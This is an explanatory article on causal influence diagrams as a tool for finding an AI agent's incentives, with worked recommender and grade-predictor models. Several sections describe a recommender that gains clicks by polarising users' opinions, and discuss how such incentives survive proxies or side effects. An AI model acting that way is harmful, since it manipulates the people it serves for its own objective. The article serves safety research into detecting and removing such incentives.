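# What causal diagrams can and cannot show about an AI agent's incentives

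## How are causal diagrams used to find an agent's incentives?

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent a decision-maker's choices, its objectives and the circumstances that connect them, and its arrows show which of these depend on which. Decision analysts developed these diagrams in the 1970s to help people make better choices. In a causal influence diagram, the arrows must also match the causes and effects in the environment. AI safety researchers use this stricter version to predict the behaviour of agents, which are systems that choose their actions to do well on some objective. Given an agent's objective and environment, researchers use the graph to identify which variables the agent would benefit from knowing and which it would benefit from influencing. They call these possible benefits the agent's incentives.

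Incentives in this sense depend more on the situation than on the program. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess player, human or artificial, who often has an incentive to capture the opponent's queen. We can know this without inspecting the player's brain or code, as long as the player is good enough at chess to do what helps it win.

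Everitt, Carey and colleagues, several of them at the AI company DeepMind, set out the method in its present form in *Agent Incentives* (2021). They define four incentives and prove that each can be tested for using only the graph. In June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues built on this formalism in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* to study how one might train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly.

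### Structural causal models and interventions

The diagrams are based on the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. It is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from its direct causes (its "parents" in the graph) and its own random term, which stands for everything the modeller left out. The model is written as a tuple $\langle \mathcal{E}, V, F, P \rangle$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of random terms, $V$ the variables, $F$ the functions and $P$ the probabilities of the random terms, which are independent of one another. No variable may cause itself, directly or indirectly, so the graph has no cycles. Once the random terms have values, the variables can be calculated one after another.

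Carey and colleagues give the example of a lecture. Whether the lecture is online ($L$) affects attendance ($A$), and both affect the students' test performance ($T$). An intervention, written $do(L = l)$, replaces the function for $L$ with the constant $l$ and leaves every other function unchanged. The attendance that would result is written $A_l$. A soft intervention replaces a variable's function with a different function of the same causes, so the variable behaves differently but isn't fixed at one value.

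Interventions can also be nested, and one of the four incentives depends on this. For example, $T_{A_l}$ is the test performance that would result if the lecture stayed in the classroom but attendance were what it would have been with the lecture online. To compute it, one finds $A_l$ in the altered model, then sets attendance to that value in the original model, keeping the same random terms in both. This isolates the part of the lecture format's effect on test performance that occurs through attendance.

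### From a causal model to a diagram of a decision

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of nodes. Decision nodes represent the agent's choices. Utility nodes have numerical values and no outgoing arrows, and the agent's objective is to maximise their expected sum, $\mathcal{U}$. All other nodes are structure nodes. An arrow into a structure or utility node marks a direct cause. An arrow into a decision node is an information link. Before making a decision, the agent observes the variables with information links into it, and no others.

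Two examples from the 2021 paper recur throughout. In the first, a recommender chooses posts for a user, and its utility is the number of clicks. The user starts with *original opinions*. The system has a *model of user opinions*, which depends on the original opinions, and it observes this model when choosing the *posts*. The posts and the original opinions together determine the user's *influenced opinions*, and the posts and the influenced opinions together determine the *clicks*. The designers want posts that suit the user's interests, but they don't want the system to get more clicks by showing the user polarising content that makes their clicks more predictable.

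The other example is a university that uses a program to predict its applicants' grades. In this invented cohort, *race* affects which *high school* a student attended, the high school affects the quality of the student's *education*, and education affects the university *grade*. *Gender* affects none of these. The program observes the high school and the gender, and outputs a *predicted grade*. Its utility is *accuracy*, which depends on the predicted grade and the actual one. The university wants accurate predictions that do not treat students differently by race or gender.

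Neither diagram contains any numbers. The papers use the term "structural causal influence model" for a diagram with a function added for every node except the decision, along with the random terms and their probabilities. A policy $\pi$ supplies the decision's missing function. It assigns a decision to each combination of observations, using a random term if the agent randomises. The decision is then a variable like any other, so the result is an ordinary structural causal model, $\mathcal{M}_\pi$, in which interventions and nested interventions have their usual meaning. An optimal policy maximises the expected utility $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}]$.

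Many fully specified models fit the same diagram. A diagram *admits* an incentive if at least one of these models has it, so the real system may not have it. Everitt and colleagues prove that their four graphical tests are sound and complete. Soundness means that when a test rules out an incentive, no model that fits the diagram has it. Completeness means that when a test fails to rule out an incentive, at least one fitting model has it, so no other test using only the graph could correctly rule it out.

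### Value of information and requisite observations

A variable has value of information if the agent could do better by observing it before deciding. The definition compares two versions of the model, one with an information link from $X$ to the decision $D$ and one without:

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}] \text{ in } \mathcal{M}_{X \to D} \; > \; \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}] \text{ in } \mathcal{M}_{X \not\to D}$$

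On each side of the comparison, the agent uses the best policy available to it. The variable cannot be downstream of the decision, because an arrow from an effect of the decision back to the decision would create a cycle.

For example, suppose half the applicants come from school A, where 80% go on to earn high grades, and half from school B, where 30% do. The program scores 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. If it observes the school, its best policy is to predict "high" for A and "low" for B, and it is right 75% of the time. If it doesn't, its best policy is to predict "high" for everyone, which is right 55% of the time. Observing the school therefore adds 0.20 to its expected score. Observing gender as well adds nothing, because the program can still be right at most 75% of the time.

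Often the graph alone is enough to show that an observation is worthless. The tool for this is d-separation, a rule for deciding whether information can pass between two variables when one already knows certain others. It looks at every path between the two, ignoring the direction of travel, and checks each middle node along the way:

- In a chain $A \to B \to C$ or a fork $A \leftarrow B \to C$, information passes unless one already knows $B$.
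- In a collider $A \to B \leftarrow C$, information passes only if one knows $B$ or something downstream of it.

The collider rule is the less intuitive of the two. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega et al., 2019) illustrates it with Pearl's example of an alarm that either a burglar or a small earthquake can set off. The two causes are independent, but once the alarm has rung, learning of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely. If the known variables block every path between $X$ and $Y$, they d-separate the two, and $X$ then carries no further information about $Y$ in any model that fits the graph.

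An observation $X$ is nonrequisite if the decision and the agent's other observations d-separate it from every utility node that the decision can affect:

$$X \perp \mathbf{U}^D \mid (\mathbf{Pa}^D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\}$$

Here $\mathbf{Pa}^D$ is the set of observations and $\mathbf{U}^D$ is the set of utility nodes downstream of $D$. Any other observation is requisite. A diagram therefore admits value of information for $X$ if and only if $X$ would be a requisite observation with the link $X \to D$ added.

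The 2019 paper gives a way to run this test by hand. You mark the decision and all observations other than $X$. You then start from a utility node downstream of the decision and walk backwards, against the arrows, through unmarked nodes. At any unmarked node you may turn around and walk forwards; after that, you may turn back only at a marked node. If any such walk reaches $X$, the diagram admits value of information for $X$. In the grade example, when high school is the variable being tested, the walk goes back from accuracy to the grade, then to education, then to high school. No walk reaches gender. Race can't be reached either, because high school is marked when race is tested and blocks the walk.

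So race has no value of information for this program, even though it may correlate strongly with grades. The 2019 paper gives a similar example of a system that uses fitness tracker data to recommend a calorie intake. The system observes a step count and an estimate of walking distance, which the tracker computes from the step count alone. The estimate is evidence about physical activity, but it adds no information beyond the step count.

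A d-connected variable, meaning one that the known variables do not d-separate from utility, may be statistically related to utility without helping the agent choose better. Everitt and colleagues therefore had to prove completeness by constructing, for every graph that passes the test, a model in which losing the observation lowers the best attainable utility. They describe their proof as the first correct one, and show that an earlier attempt by Nielsen and Jensen used a criterion that would have missed the high school in the grade example.

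Nonrequisite observations also matter for the other incentives. There is always an optimal policy that ignores them, so deleting their information links doesn't lower the best attainable utility. Deleting these links produces a graph called the minimal reduction. In the grade example, the link from gender disappears. The recommender's graph stays the same because its only observation, the model of user opinions, carries information about the clicks through the original opinions.

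### Response incentives

A useful observation is also one that moves the decision, and so is anything that moves the observation. This is the idea behind the response incentive. A policy responds to $X$ if, for some setting $\varepsilon$ of the random terms and some value $x$, an intervention on $X$ changes the decision:

$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$$

A variable $X$ has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. The agent fixes its policy before the intervention, so responding means that the same policy produces a different decision $D$ when the intervention changes $X$. The graphical condition is a directed path from $X$ to $D$ in the minimal reduction.

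For the grade predictor, race passes this test because the minimal reduction still has a path from race through high school to the predicted grade. No path runs from gender, because the reduction removed its only arrow. This difference matters for counterfactual fairness, a standard under which a decision is unfair if changing a person's race or gender, and letting the consequences follow, would have changed the decision. An older graphical test, by Kusner and colleagues, checks only whether the sensitive attribute lies upstream of the decision, so it finds that unfairness is possible for both race and gender. Everitt and colleagues prove that there is a response incentive on the attribute exactly when every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair. In this example, the objective gives the program an incentive to be unfair about race but not about gender.

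They suggest hiding the high school from the program, which removes the response incentive on race. But race then gains value of information, because no other observation now stands between it and the grade. A program that later gained access to race would use it. With the numbers above, the change also lowers accuracy from 75% to 55%.

Response incentives are sometimes desirable. For example, a designer who gives an AI system a shutdown button would want the system to have a response incentive on the button.

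### Value of control and instrumental control incentives

A variable has value of control if the agent could do better by choosing how that variable behaves. The definition lets the agent pick, along with its policy, a new function $g^X$ for $X$, in other words a soft intervention. Write $\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M})$ for the highest expected utility that any policy can reach in a model $\mathcal{M}$, and $\mathcal{M}_{g^X}$ for the same model with the new function in place. Value of control is positive if

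$$\max_{g^X} \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{g^X}) \; > \; \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M})$$

The fitness tracker shows why the intervention has to be soft. Fixing the step count at one number would only destroy evidence, but making the count more accurate, say with a firmware update, would let the system give better advice. Control can therefore help the agent directly, by changing something the objective depends on, or indirectly, by giving the agent better information. The graphical test covers both cases. The diagram admits positive value of control for $X$ if and only if the minimal reduction has a directed path from $X$ to a utility node.

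Information can flow along a causal arrow in either direction, but influence flows only forwards, so a variable can have value of information without having value of control. In the 2019 paper, dirty gym clothes are evidence that the user has exercised, so the calorie system could gain from knowing about them but would gain nothing from dirtying them.

In the recommender, every node except the decision has a path to the clicks, so all of them admit value of control, including the user's original opinions, which the system cannot change. Carey and colleagues saw this as a shortcoming. By the same definition, a chess program would benefit from controlling whether its opponent resigns immediately, even if it has no way to cause the resignation. Predicting what an agent will do requires a concept limited to variables that its decision can affect.

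The instrumental control incentive is that notion, and it uses a nested intervention. Write $X_d$ for the value that $X$ would take if the agent chose $d$. Then $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is the utility that would result if $X$ took that value while the agent's actual decision still had all its other effects. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some alternative decision $d$ in some possible set of observations $\mathbf{pa}^D$ gives

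$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U} - \mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D\,] \neq 0$$

*Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, gives a plainer account. It splits the agent's decision into two hypothetical copies, one that affects the world only through $X$ and one that affects it in every other way. The incentive exists if the first copy affects utility.

In a toy example, a recommender can show a user a political or an apolitical post. A political post gets one click and polarises the user, and a polarised user clicks twice more. The best choice is the political post, which gets three clicks in total. If the recommender still showed the political post but the user had the opinions that an apolitical post would have left, it would get only one click. Because the number of clicks changes, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

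In this toy model, control over those opinions still has zero value, because the optimal policy already polarises the user and being able to set the opinions freely would add nothing. Instrumental control incentives and value of control are more closely related on graphs than in individual models. A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through $X$ or ends at $X$. Any diagram that meets this condition for a structure or utility node also admits value of control for that node.

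An agent has no incentive to control a variable if no path leads from that variable to a utility node, even if every optimal policy alters it in the same way as a side effect. In the recommender, the influenced opinions do lie on a path from posts to clicks. Everitt and colleagues propose to break that path by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions.

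The table gives the result of each test for every node in the two original diagrams.

| Incentive | Test on the graph | Recommender | Grade predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | $X$ is not downstream of $D$, and would be requisite if the agent observed it | original opinions, model of user opinions | high school, education, grade |
| Response incentive | directed path from $X$ to $D$ in the minimal reduction | original opinions, model of user opinions | race, high school |
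| Value of control | directed path from $X$ to a utility node in the minimal reduction | every node except the decision | race, high school, education, grade, accuracy |
| Instrumental control incentive | directed path from $D$ through $X$ to a utility node | influenced opinions, clicks | accuracy |

Earlier papers use different terms. The 2019 paper uses "observation incentive" for value of information and "intervention incentive" for value of control. The instrumental control incentive was first called a "control incentive".

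### What the tests assume

All four tests apply to diagrams with a single decision. A program that learns to predict from labelled examples fits this form because it makes one decision per case. An agent that acts over many steps also fits if one treats its whole policy as a single choice. Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out that one can then no longer tell which of the agent's separate actions an incentive attaches to, and that this approach does not work when there are several agents.

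The alternative is to analyse one decision at a time, holding the policies at all other decisions fixed. But policies adapt. An opponent who learns that you have gained some information may play more cautiously, and you may end up worse off than without it. The same authors give an example from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. In an "actor-critic" design, one component, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, scores them. The actor's utility is its score, and the state of the world does not lie on the path from action to score, so by the single-decision test the actor has no incentive to control the state. Yet it behaves as if it had one, because the critic learns to predict the rewards that the state brings.

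The definitions also refer to optimal policies, and real systems are rarely optimal. The 2019 paper defends this on the grounds that systems approach rational behaviour as they become more intelligent, so rational behaviour gives a clue to what they strive towards. How useful that clue is depends on how capable the system is, which the graph does not show.

Finally, someone has to supply the graph. It must be acyclic, and any common cause of two variables must appear as a separate node, because the random terms are independent. Every arrow must be causal, whereas older work on influence diagrams often required only that whatever a decision affects lie downstream of it.

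### The limits that the authors name

In the closing discussion of their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues describe the reliance on structure as both a strength and a weakness. The conclusions hold even when nobody knows the quantitative relationships between the variables, but they do not help with finer comparisons, such as the relative strength of different incentives. The causal relationships also have to be known. Everitt and colleagues say this difficulty is common to all causal models, but they think it is partly eased here because many of the relationships follow from how designers build an agent and its objective. Finally, causal diagrams, in their words, "struggle to express dynamically changing causal relationships".

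In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the graphical tests can overestimate incentives, because a graph may permit an incentive that the actual probabilities do not produce. They expect such cases to be rare, by analogy with a known result about d-separation. They also note that the diagram must be known, and hope for more systematic modelling principles. They are more specific than the later paper about changing relationships, which are difficult to represent when the outcome of an earlier node determines the structure of part of the graph. Decision trees and game trees, which draw a separate branch for every outcome, handle this more flexibly but take up much more room.

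The 2019 list also includes the restrictions to optimal agents and single decisions, as well as two items that the 2021 discussion leaves out. First, the diagrams suit agents that reason causally about their own choices. An agent that treated its decision as evidence about that decision's causes might need a different theory of incentives. Second, an agent acts on its beliefs, which may be wrong. A recommender with mistaken beliefs about its users could have incentives that no accurate diagram of those users would show. To address this, the authors point to networks of influence diagrams, which add nodes for agents' beliefs, as a subject for later work.

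## Why does a diagram show possible incentives and not their strength?

The first limit that Everitt and colleagues named in 2021 is that their method does not compare the strength of incentives. This follows from what the graphical tests prove. The test for an instrumental control incentive, for example, looks for a directed path from the decision $D$ through a variable $X$ to a utility node. If there is no such path, and the diagram is right, the incentive is absent whatever numbers the real system has. Finding a path shows only that at least one set of numbers would produce the incentive, and those numbers may be very different from the real system's.

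### What follows when there is no path

The proof of the negative result uses the definition of the incentive, which compares the agent's utility $\mathcal{U}$ with $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$, the utility that would result if $X$ alone took the value it would have had under another decision $d$. If no directed path runs from $D$ through $X$ to a utility node, there is no directed path from $D$ to $X$ or none from $X$ to a utility node.

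- Suppose no directed path runs from $D$ to $X$. Then the calculation of $X$ never uses the decision, so $X_d(\varepsilon) = X(\varepsilon)$ for every setting $\varepsilon$ of the random terms. Putting $X_d$ in place of $X$ changes nothing.
- Suppose no directed path runs from $X$ to a utility node. Then the calculation of the utilities never uses $X$. The other decision may well give $X$ a different value, but every utility stays the same.

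Either way, $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = \mathcal{U}(\varepsilon)$ for every $\varepsilon$. The two quantities therefore have the same average, however likely each value of $\varepsilon$ is and whatever the agent has observed, so there is no incentive.

This argument doesn't use any numbers, and the equality holds under every policy, including bad ones. The test for response incentives gives a weaker guarantee. Its soundness proof shows that at least one optimal policy ignores $X$, but other optimal policies may still respond to it. For example, if a school's applicants earn high grades exactly half the time, both predictions are equally likely to be right, and a grade predictor that observes gender could use it to break the tie without losing any accuracy. The test correctly rules out a response incentive on gender because the predictor gains nothing by using it, but an optimal predictor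 might still do so.

### What follows when there is a path

Everitt and colleagues prove the positive result by constructing a model. They pick one directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility node and let every variable on it be 0 or 1. Each variable after the decision copies the one before it, and every variable off the path is always 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1, which gives a utility of 1. If $X$ instead took the value it would have had under the decision 0, that 0 would pass down the rest of the path and the utility would be 0. Because this change to $X$ would change the utility, the model has the incentive.

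For the recommender, the construction gives a model in which political posts polarise everyone who sees them, polarised users always click, and other users never do. The direct arrow from posts to clicks has no effect in this model. Real users don't behave this way, but the proof only requires a model that fits the diagram.

The graph doesn't show how strong an incentive is, because the strength can change while the arrows stay the same. In the construction above, if the utility node multiplies the value it copies by 1,000 or by 0.001, the agent stands to lose 1,000 or 0.001. The length of the path makes no difference, because each variable passes on the full value. Any diagram that admits the incentive therefore fits models in which it is arbitrarily large or small.

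The completeness proofs for value of information and response incentives also use artificial models, which are more intricate. A simple case has two independent random signs, $S_0$ and $S_1$, each equally likely to be $-1$ or $1$. The agent observes $W = S_0$ and $O = S_0 \cdot S_1$, chooses $D$ from $-1$, 0 and 1, and earns $D \cdot S_1$. Neither observation alone gives any information about $S_1$, but their product is $S_1$, because $S_0 \cdot S_0 = 1$. An agent that observes both can always earn 1, while an agent without $W$ can expect at most 0. $W$ is therefore very valuable in this model, but only because $O$ encodes $S_1$ in a way that $W$ decodes. When a diagram admits value of information by a path of this kind, the proof relies on a model that may be very different from the real situation.

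### Three recommenders with one diagram

An example with more realistic numbers shows how much one diagram leaves undetermined. A recommender shows a user either an apolitical or a political post. The post affects whether the user becomes polarised, and both the post and the user's opinion affect whether the user clicks. The utility is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. In all three models below, the user ends up polarised with probability 0.1 after an apolitical post and 0.6 after a political one. The models differ only in what makes users click.

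In Model A, the chance of a click is 0.30 for either post, plus 0.20 if the user is polarised. An apolitical post gets $0.30 + 0.1 \times 0.20 = 0.32$ clicks on average, and a political post gets $0.30 + 0.6 \times 0.20 = 0.42$, so the recommender shows the political post. If the user instead had the opinions that an apolitical post would have left, the political post would get 0.32, so the whole gain of 0.10 comes from the change in the user's opinions.

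In Model B, the chance of a click is 0.40 for an apolitical post and 0.30 for a political one, and either chance rises by 0.02 if the user is polarised. The average chances are 0.402 and 0.312, so the recommender shows the apolitical post. If it showed that post but the user had the opinions that a political post would have produced, the average chance of a click would be $0.40 + 0.6 \times 0.02 = 0.412$. Since 0.412 differs from 0.402, the recommender meets the formal definition of having an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

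**Model C.** The chance of a click is 0.30 for an apolitical post and 0.40 for a political one, whatever the user's opinions. The recommender shows the political post. Changing the user's opinions without changing the post would not affect the number of clicks, so there is no incentive to change them.

In each model, the effect through opinion is a product of two differences. Write $q_d$ for the chance that post $d$ leaves the user polarised, $d^*$ for the best post, and $b$ for the extra chance of a click from a polarised user. Then, for the other post $d$,

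$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U} - \mathcal{U}_{X_d}] = (q_{d^*} - q_d) \times b$$

where $X$ is the user's opinion. The table gives the results.

| Model | Clicks, apolitical post | Clicks, political post | Best post | Effect through opinion | Users polarised under the best post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.32 | 0.42 | political | +0.10 | 60% |
| B | 0.402 | 0.312 | apolitical | −0.010 | 10% |
| C | 0.30 | 0.40 | political | 0 | 60% |

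The definition requires only that the effect differ from zero, so the incentive is present in both Models A and B, even though the effect is ten times larger in A and has the opposite sign. In A, the recommender would lose clicks if its post stopped influencing opinions. In B, it would gain clicks if it could polarise the user while still showing an apolitical post. It can't do both because it makes only one choice, and the apolitical post's direct advantage (0.10) outweighs the clicks it loses through opinion (0.010). Carey and colleagues explain that the agent can benefit from controlling the variable, or would lose utility if it lost that control, which covers both cases.

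The incentive in Model B could still matter to a designer. If a later version of the recommender could also choose which comments to display under a post, it might polarise users while still showing them the apolitical post. But the incentive doesn't predict what the present recommender does, since it chooses the less polarising option. Nor does the absence of an incentive rule out polarisation, since Model C has no incentive on opinions and yet polarises as many users as Model A.

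For a question-answering system, it can be unclear whether influencing the world would raise or lower its reward. Everitt and colleagues (2019) consider a system that earns reward for correct predictions, which people read and act on. A path runs from the answer through the state of the world to the reward. If a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may lose confidence and make the prediction come true. If the system predicts a share price, traders who act on the prediction may move the price and make it wrong. The diagram shows the same path whether this influence helps the system or hurts it.

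A stricter concept, intent, can separate Models A and B once the numbers are available. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) sets out two versions of intent, both based on why the best policy beats a worse one. One version, which he calls additive intent, comes from earlier work by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner and by Ward and colleagues. An agent has additive intent to influence a variable if the worse policy would do at least as well as the best one when the variable takes the values it has under the best policy. In Model A, an apolitical post combined with the opinions that a political post leaves would get 0.42 clicks, the same as the best policy, so the recommender intends to influence opinions. In Model B, a political post combined with the opinions that an apolitical post leaves would get 0.302 clicks, well below the best policy's 0.402, so the recommender does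 not intend to influence opinions.

Carey's addition, subtractive intent, gives the same answers here. It is present if the best policy would do no better than the worse one when the variable took the values it has under the worse policy. But he also proves that both versions of intent have the same graphical test as the instrumental control incentive. The diagram allows for intent whenever it contains the path, so it still can't distinguish A from B.

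Even when a model specifies every number, the size of an effect depends on the unit used to measure it. If the recommender counted each click as 100 points instead of 1, the effect in Model A would rise from 0.10 to 10, but the recommender would behave exactly as before. Comparing two effects within one model avoids this problem. In Model B, the effect through opinion is a tenth of the direct effect in any unit. But finding that ratio, the sign of an effect, or a bound on its size requires knowing more about the system than the diagram's arrows show.

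### When effects cancel

Model C has no incentive because one link, the arrow from opinion to clicks, has no effect. Deleting that arrow would make the test give the right answer. A false alarm is harder to spot when every arrow has a real effect but the effects cancel.

Suppose that polarised users in Model A also cause trouble, for example by complaining, and that each one lowers the recommender's utility by 0.20. The diagram then has a second utility node, with an arrow from opinion. The expected utility is $0.42 - 0.6 \times 0.20 = 0.30$ for the political post and $0.32 - 0.1 \times 0.20 = 0.30$ for the apolitical post. The effect through opinion is $0.5 \times (0.20 - 0.20) = 0$, so there is no instrumental control incentive on opinions, even though two paths run through them and each affects utility.

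The cancellation occurs only when the cost is exactly 0.2. If the cost is 0.19, the effect is $0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.005$ and the incentive returns. The political post now earns 0.306 and the apolitical post 0.301, so an optimal recommender shows the political post. If the cost is 0.21, the posts earn 0.294 and 0.299, and the recommender switches to the apolitical post. It then has an incentive to keep users from becoming polarised, which the designers would presumably want. The graphical test gives the same result for all three costs.

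A weak incentive can still have a large effect on behaviour. With a cost of 0.19, an exact maximiser polarises 60% of users for a gain of 0.005, just as it did for a gain of 0.10. Strength matters when something else competes with the incentive. If political posts were 0.02 less attractive to click on, the maximiser would still polarise users for a gain of 0.10, but not for a gain of 0.005. Strength also matters when the agent has to learn from experience. A system that compares the average results of the two posts would need to show each about 180 times before a difference of 0.10 reached two standard errors, and about 70,000 times for a difference of 0.005.

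Effects can also cancel across people. Suppose half the users click more when polarised, by 0.20, and the other half click less, by the same amount. A recommender that can't distinguish the two groups has no incentive to influence opinions, because the average effect is zero. If it learns which group a user belongs to, it has an incentive of 0.10 in both groups, to polarise the first and to avoid polarising the second. The definition uses expected utility given what the agent observes, so personalisation can create an incentive even when the average effect is zero.

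In 1995 Christopher Meek proved that cancellation is rare in the related problem of d-separation. Two d-connected variables can be statistically independent if the probabilities happen to balance, but almost all probability distributions that fit the graph make them dependent. "Almost all" here means that if one drew the probabilities at random from a continuous range, the chance of hitting an exception would be zero. In 2019 Everitt and colleagues suggested that the result "could likely be adapted" to incentives, but they did not give a proof.

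The suggestion is correct for the instrumental control incentive in the recommender. The effect through opinion is a product of two differences, so it is zero only if one of them is exactly zero. Effects close to zero are much more common. Consider a model in which clicks depend only on whether the user is polarised, as in Model A before the added cost. It has four probabilities, which are the chance of polarisation after each of the two posts and the chance of a click from a polarised and from an unpolarised user. If all four are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the effect is smaller than 0.01 in magnitude about 15% of the time. If the path were a longer chain of such yes-or-no variables, small effects would be even more common, because each extra link would multiply the effect by another number between −1 and 1. The rarity of exact cancellation is therefore little assurance that an incentive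 is large enough to notice.

The suggestion fails for value of information. In the earlier grade example, 80% of applicants from school A and 30% of those from school B earned high grades. If school B's figure were 60% instead, the best prediction would be "high" for both schools, and the program would be right 70% of the time whether or not it observed the school. The school would still carry information about the grade, but not enough to change any decision. The same is true for any two figures above 50%, or any two below, so the result doesn't depend on a delicate balance. If one draws both figures at random between 0 and 100%, observing the school has no value in half the models.

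The response incentive on race disappears in the same cases, even though the diagram allows one. When the program's best policy is to predict "high" for everyone, nothing about an applicant affects the prediction. This happens because the program has only two options, so small differences in the odds often don't change which one is better. If it instead had to state the probability of a high grade and was scored on how accurate that probability was, any difference between the schools would be useful to it.

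Random draws are a doubtful guide to systems that people design, because a designer who adds a penalty for polarisation may be aiming for the exact value that removes the incentive. A small error in measuring the gain would then leave an incentive in one direction or the other. Diagrams can also suggest an incentive where none exists, because some arrows operate only in certain circumstances.

### Influence without an incentive

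A missing path rules out an incentive in every model, but it does not rule out influence. Model C's recommender polarises 60% of the users who see its posts but gains nothing by it. Political posts get more clicks for other reasons, and the polarisation is a side effect. Carey gives a similar example where the most persuasive videos are also the ones the user would have preferred to click on before any change in preferences.

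To cover these cases, Carey defines an *impact incentive*, which depends on a baseline policy, a measure of distance between values of the variable, and a threshold. An impact incentive is present if every optimal policy moves the variable further than the threshold from its baseline value, for at least some setting of the random terms. In Model C, suppose the baseline policy is to show the apolitical post, and the distance is 1 if the user's opinions differ and 0 if they don't. Some users would become polarised after the political post but not after the apolitical one. The only optimal policy is to show the political post, so there is an impact incentive on opinions for any threshold below 1.

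The graphical test requires both the variable and a utility node to be downstream of the decision, though not necessarily on the same path. Both conditions are necessary. If the variable is not downstream of the decision, no policy can change it. If no utility node is downstream, every policy is optimal, including the baseline policy, which leaves the variable at its baseline value. To show that the two conditions are enough, Carey again builds a model in which nodes copy values. The decision is 0 or 1, and its value is copied along one path to the utility and along another to the variable. The agent must choose 1 to earn a utility of 1, which also sets the variable to 1, whereas a baseline policy of choosing 0 leaves the variable at 0.

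This test flags more variables than the one for instrumental control. Any structure node on a path from the decision to a utility node is downstream of the decision, so it passes both tests, while a pure side effect, which has no path to a utility node, passes only the test for impact. The definition of an impact incentive includes a threshold, but the graphical test does not depend on it. A diagram admits an impact incentive if one exists for some model, distance, threshold and baseline. Whether a given model has one can depend on the baseline. Model B's recommender has no impact incentive on opinions relative to a baseline of apolitical posts, because it shows those anyway, but it does have one relative to a baseline of political posts, because it leaves fewer users polarised.

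The two concepts call for different remedies. A designer can remove an instrumental control incentive by changing the objective so that influence on the variable no longer counts. The proposal to reward the recommender for the clicks that users would have given with their original opinions does this, and Carey calls such a goal a path-specific objective. It stops the system from gaining by manipulation, but users' opinions may still drift as a side effect of its posts. Carey says that the approach works only if the variable is robust to unintentional influence, and that when this holds is an open question.

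The alternative is an impact measure, which penalises the system for moving the variable away from its baseline value. Carey suggests this for cases where designers want to prevent any drift, for example when political content creators are pushing users towards extremism and the recommender should counteract them. An impact measure gives the system an instrumental control incentive it may not have had before, because the system now gets more utility by keeping opinions near the baseline. On the diagram, this protective incentive and an incentive to manipulate users both appear as the same path from posts through opinions to utility.

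Whether an influence counts as a side effect can also depend on how the modeller draws the agent. Carey, who credits the example to Paul Christiano, describes a Q-learning system, which learns to estimate the reward each action will bring and then picks the action with the highest estimate. If the whole system is treated as an agent that maximises reward, the next state of the world lies on the path from action to reward, and the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on that state. But the modeller can also treat only the part that picks the action as the agent. Its utility is then the estimate, which depends on the current state and the action, so the next state is a side effect. The physical system is the same in both diagrams, and Carey notes that any harmful influence on the next state may be just as finely tuned to the objective in the second as in the first. The actor-critic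 design raises the same difficulty.

Carey and colleagues warned in 2020 that the absence of an incentive can also mislead when one variable acts as a proxy for another, so that an incentive on the first leads to the same decisions as an incentive on the second would. Suppose a recommender gets more clicks from angry users, and anger also makes their opinions more extreme, but opinions have no effect on clicks. The diagram shows no instrumental control incentive on opinions. A recommender that makes users angry will still make their opinions more extreme, as reliably as it would if extreme opinions increased clicks.

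### The case for leaving the numbers out

Everitt and colleagues also see a practical advantage in leaving out numbers. They wrote in 2019 that modellers often know a system's rough structure, or can guess it with some confidence, without knowing the exact relationships between its variables. If the structure is also uncertain, modellers can easily repeat the analysis for several candidate diagrams. Carey and colleagues add that this kind of analysis applies to a whole way of training a system. Developers can use it to look for problems before they have a trained model to examine.

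The argument is most convincing for negative conclusions. If the recommender earns its reward from predicted clicks that don't depend on how its posts change the user, then no path runs from its posts through the user's opinions to its utility. The incentive is gone in Models A, B and C and in every other model that fits the new diagram. The designers don't have to find out how easily their users become polarised or how much more polarised users click. Those numbers would be hard to obtain without exposing people to the influence the designers want to avoid, and they could change after the system is in use.

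The argument is weaker for positive conclusions. A designer who finds the path in the original diagram can't tell from it whether the recommender is like Model A, Model B or Model C. If the diagram allows incentives on ten variables, it doesn't show which one to deal with first, or whether a redesign that removes one of them would be worth the lost clicks.

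## What can be said when the numbers are partly known?

Designers usually know more about a system than the arrows in its diagram. They may know every number, or only the direction of each effect. An outsider may know neither and have only observed the system's behavior. How much someone can conclude about the agent depends on which of these kinds of information they have.

### Sizes from a full model

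Everitt and colleagues define three of their incentives by comparing two expected utilities. In a fully specified model, the difference between them measures the value of information, the value of control or the effect of a decision through one variable, depending on the incentive.

To see all three in one model, take Model A, where the political post gets 0.42 clicks on average and the apolitical post 0.32. Suppose the basic 0.30 chance of a click on a political post is an average over two equally large groups. Users who follow politics click with probability 0.50, and the rest with probability 0.10. Everything else stays the same, including the extra 0.20 from polarised users.

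A recommender that can't tell the groups apart shows everyone the political post and gets an average of 0.42 clicks. If it could tell them apart, it would show the political post to users who follow politics (0.62 clicks) and the apolitical post to the others (0.32), for an average of 0.47. Observing users' interests is therefore worth 0.05 clicks. If the original recommender could instead set users' opinions, it would polarise everyone and get 0.50, so controlling opinions is worth 0.08. The effect through opinions is 0.10, as before.

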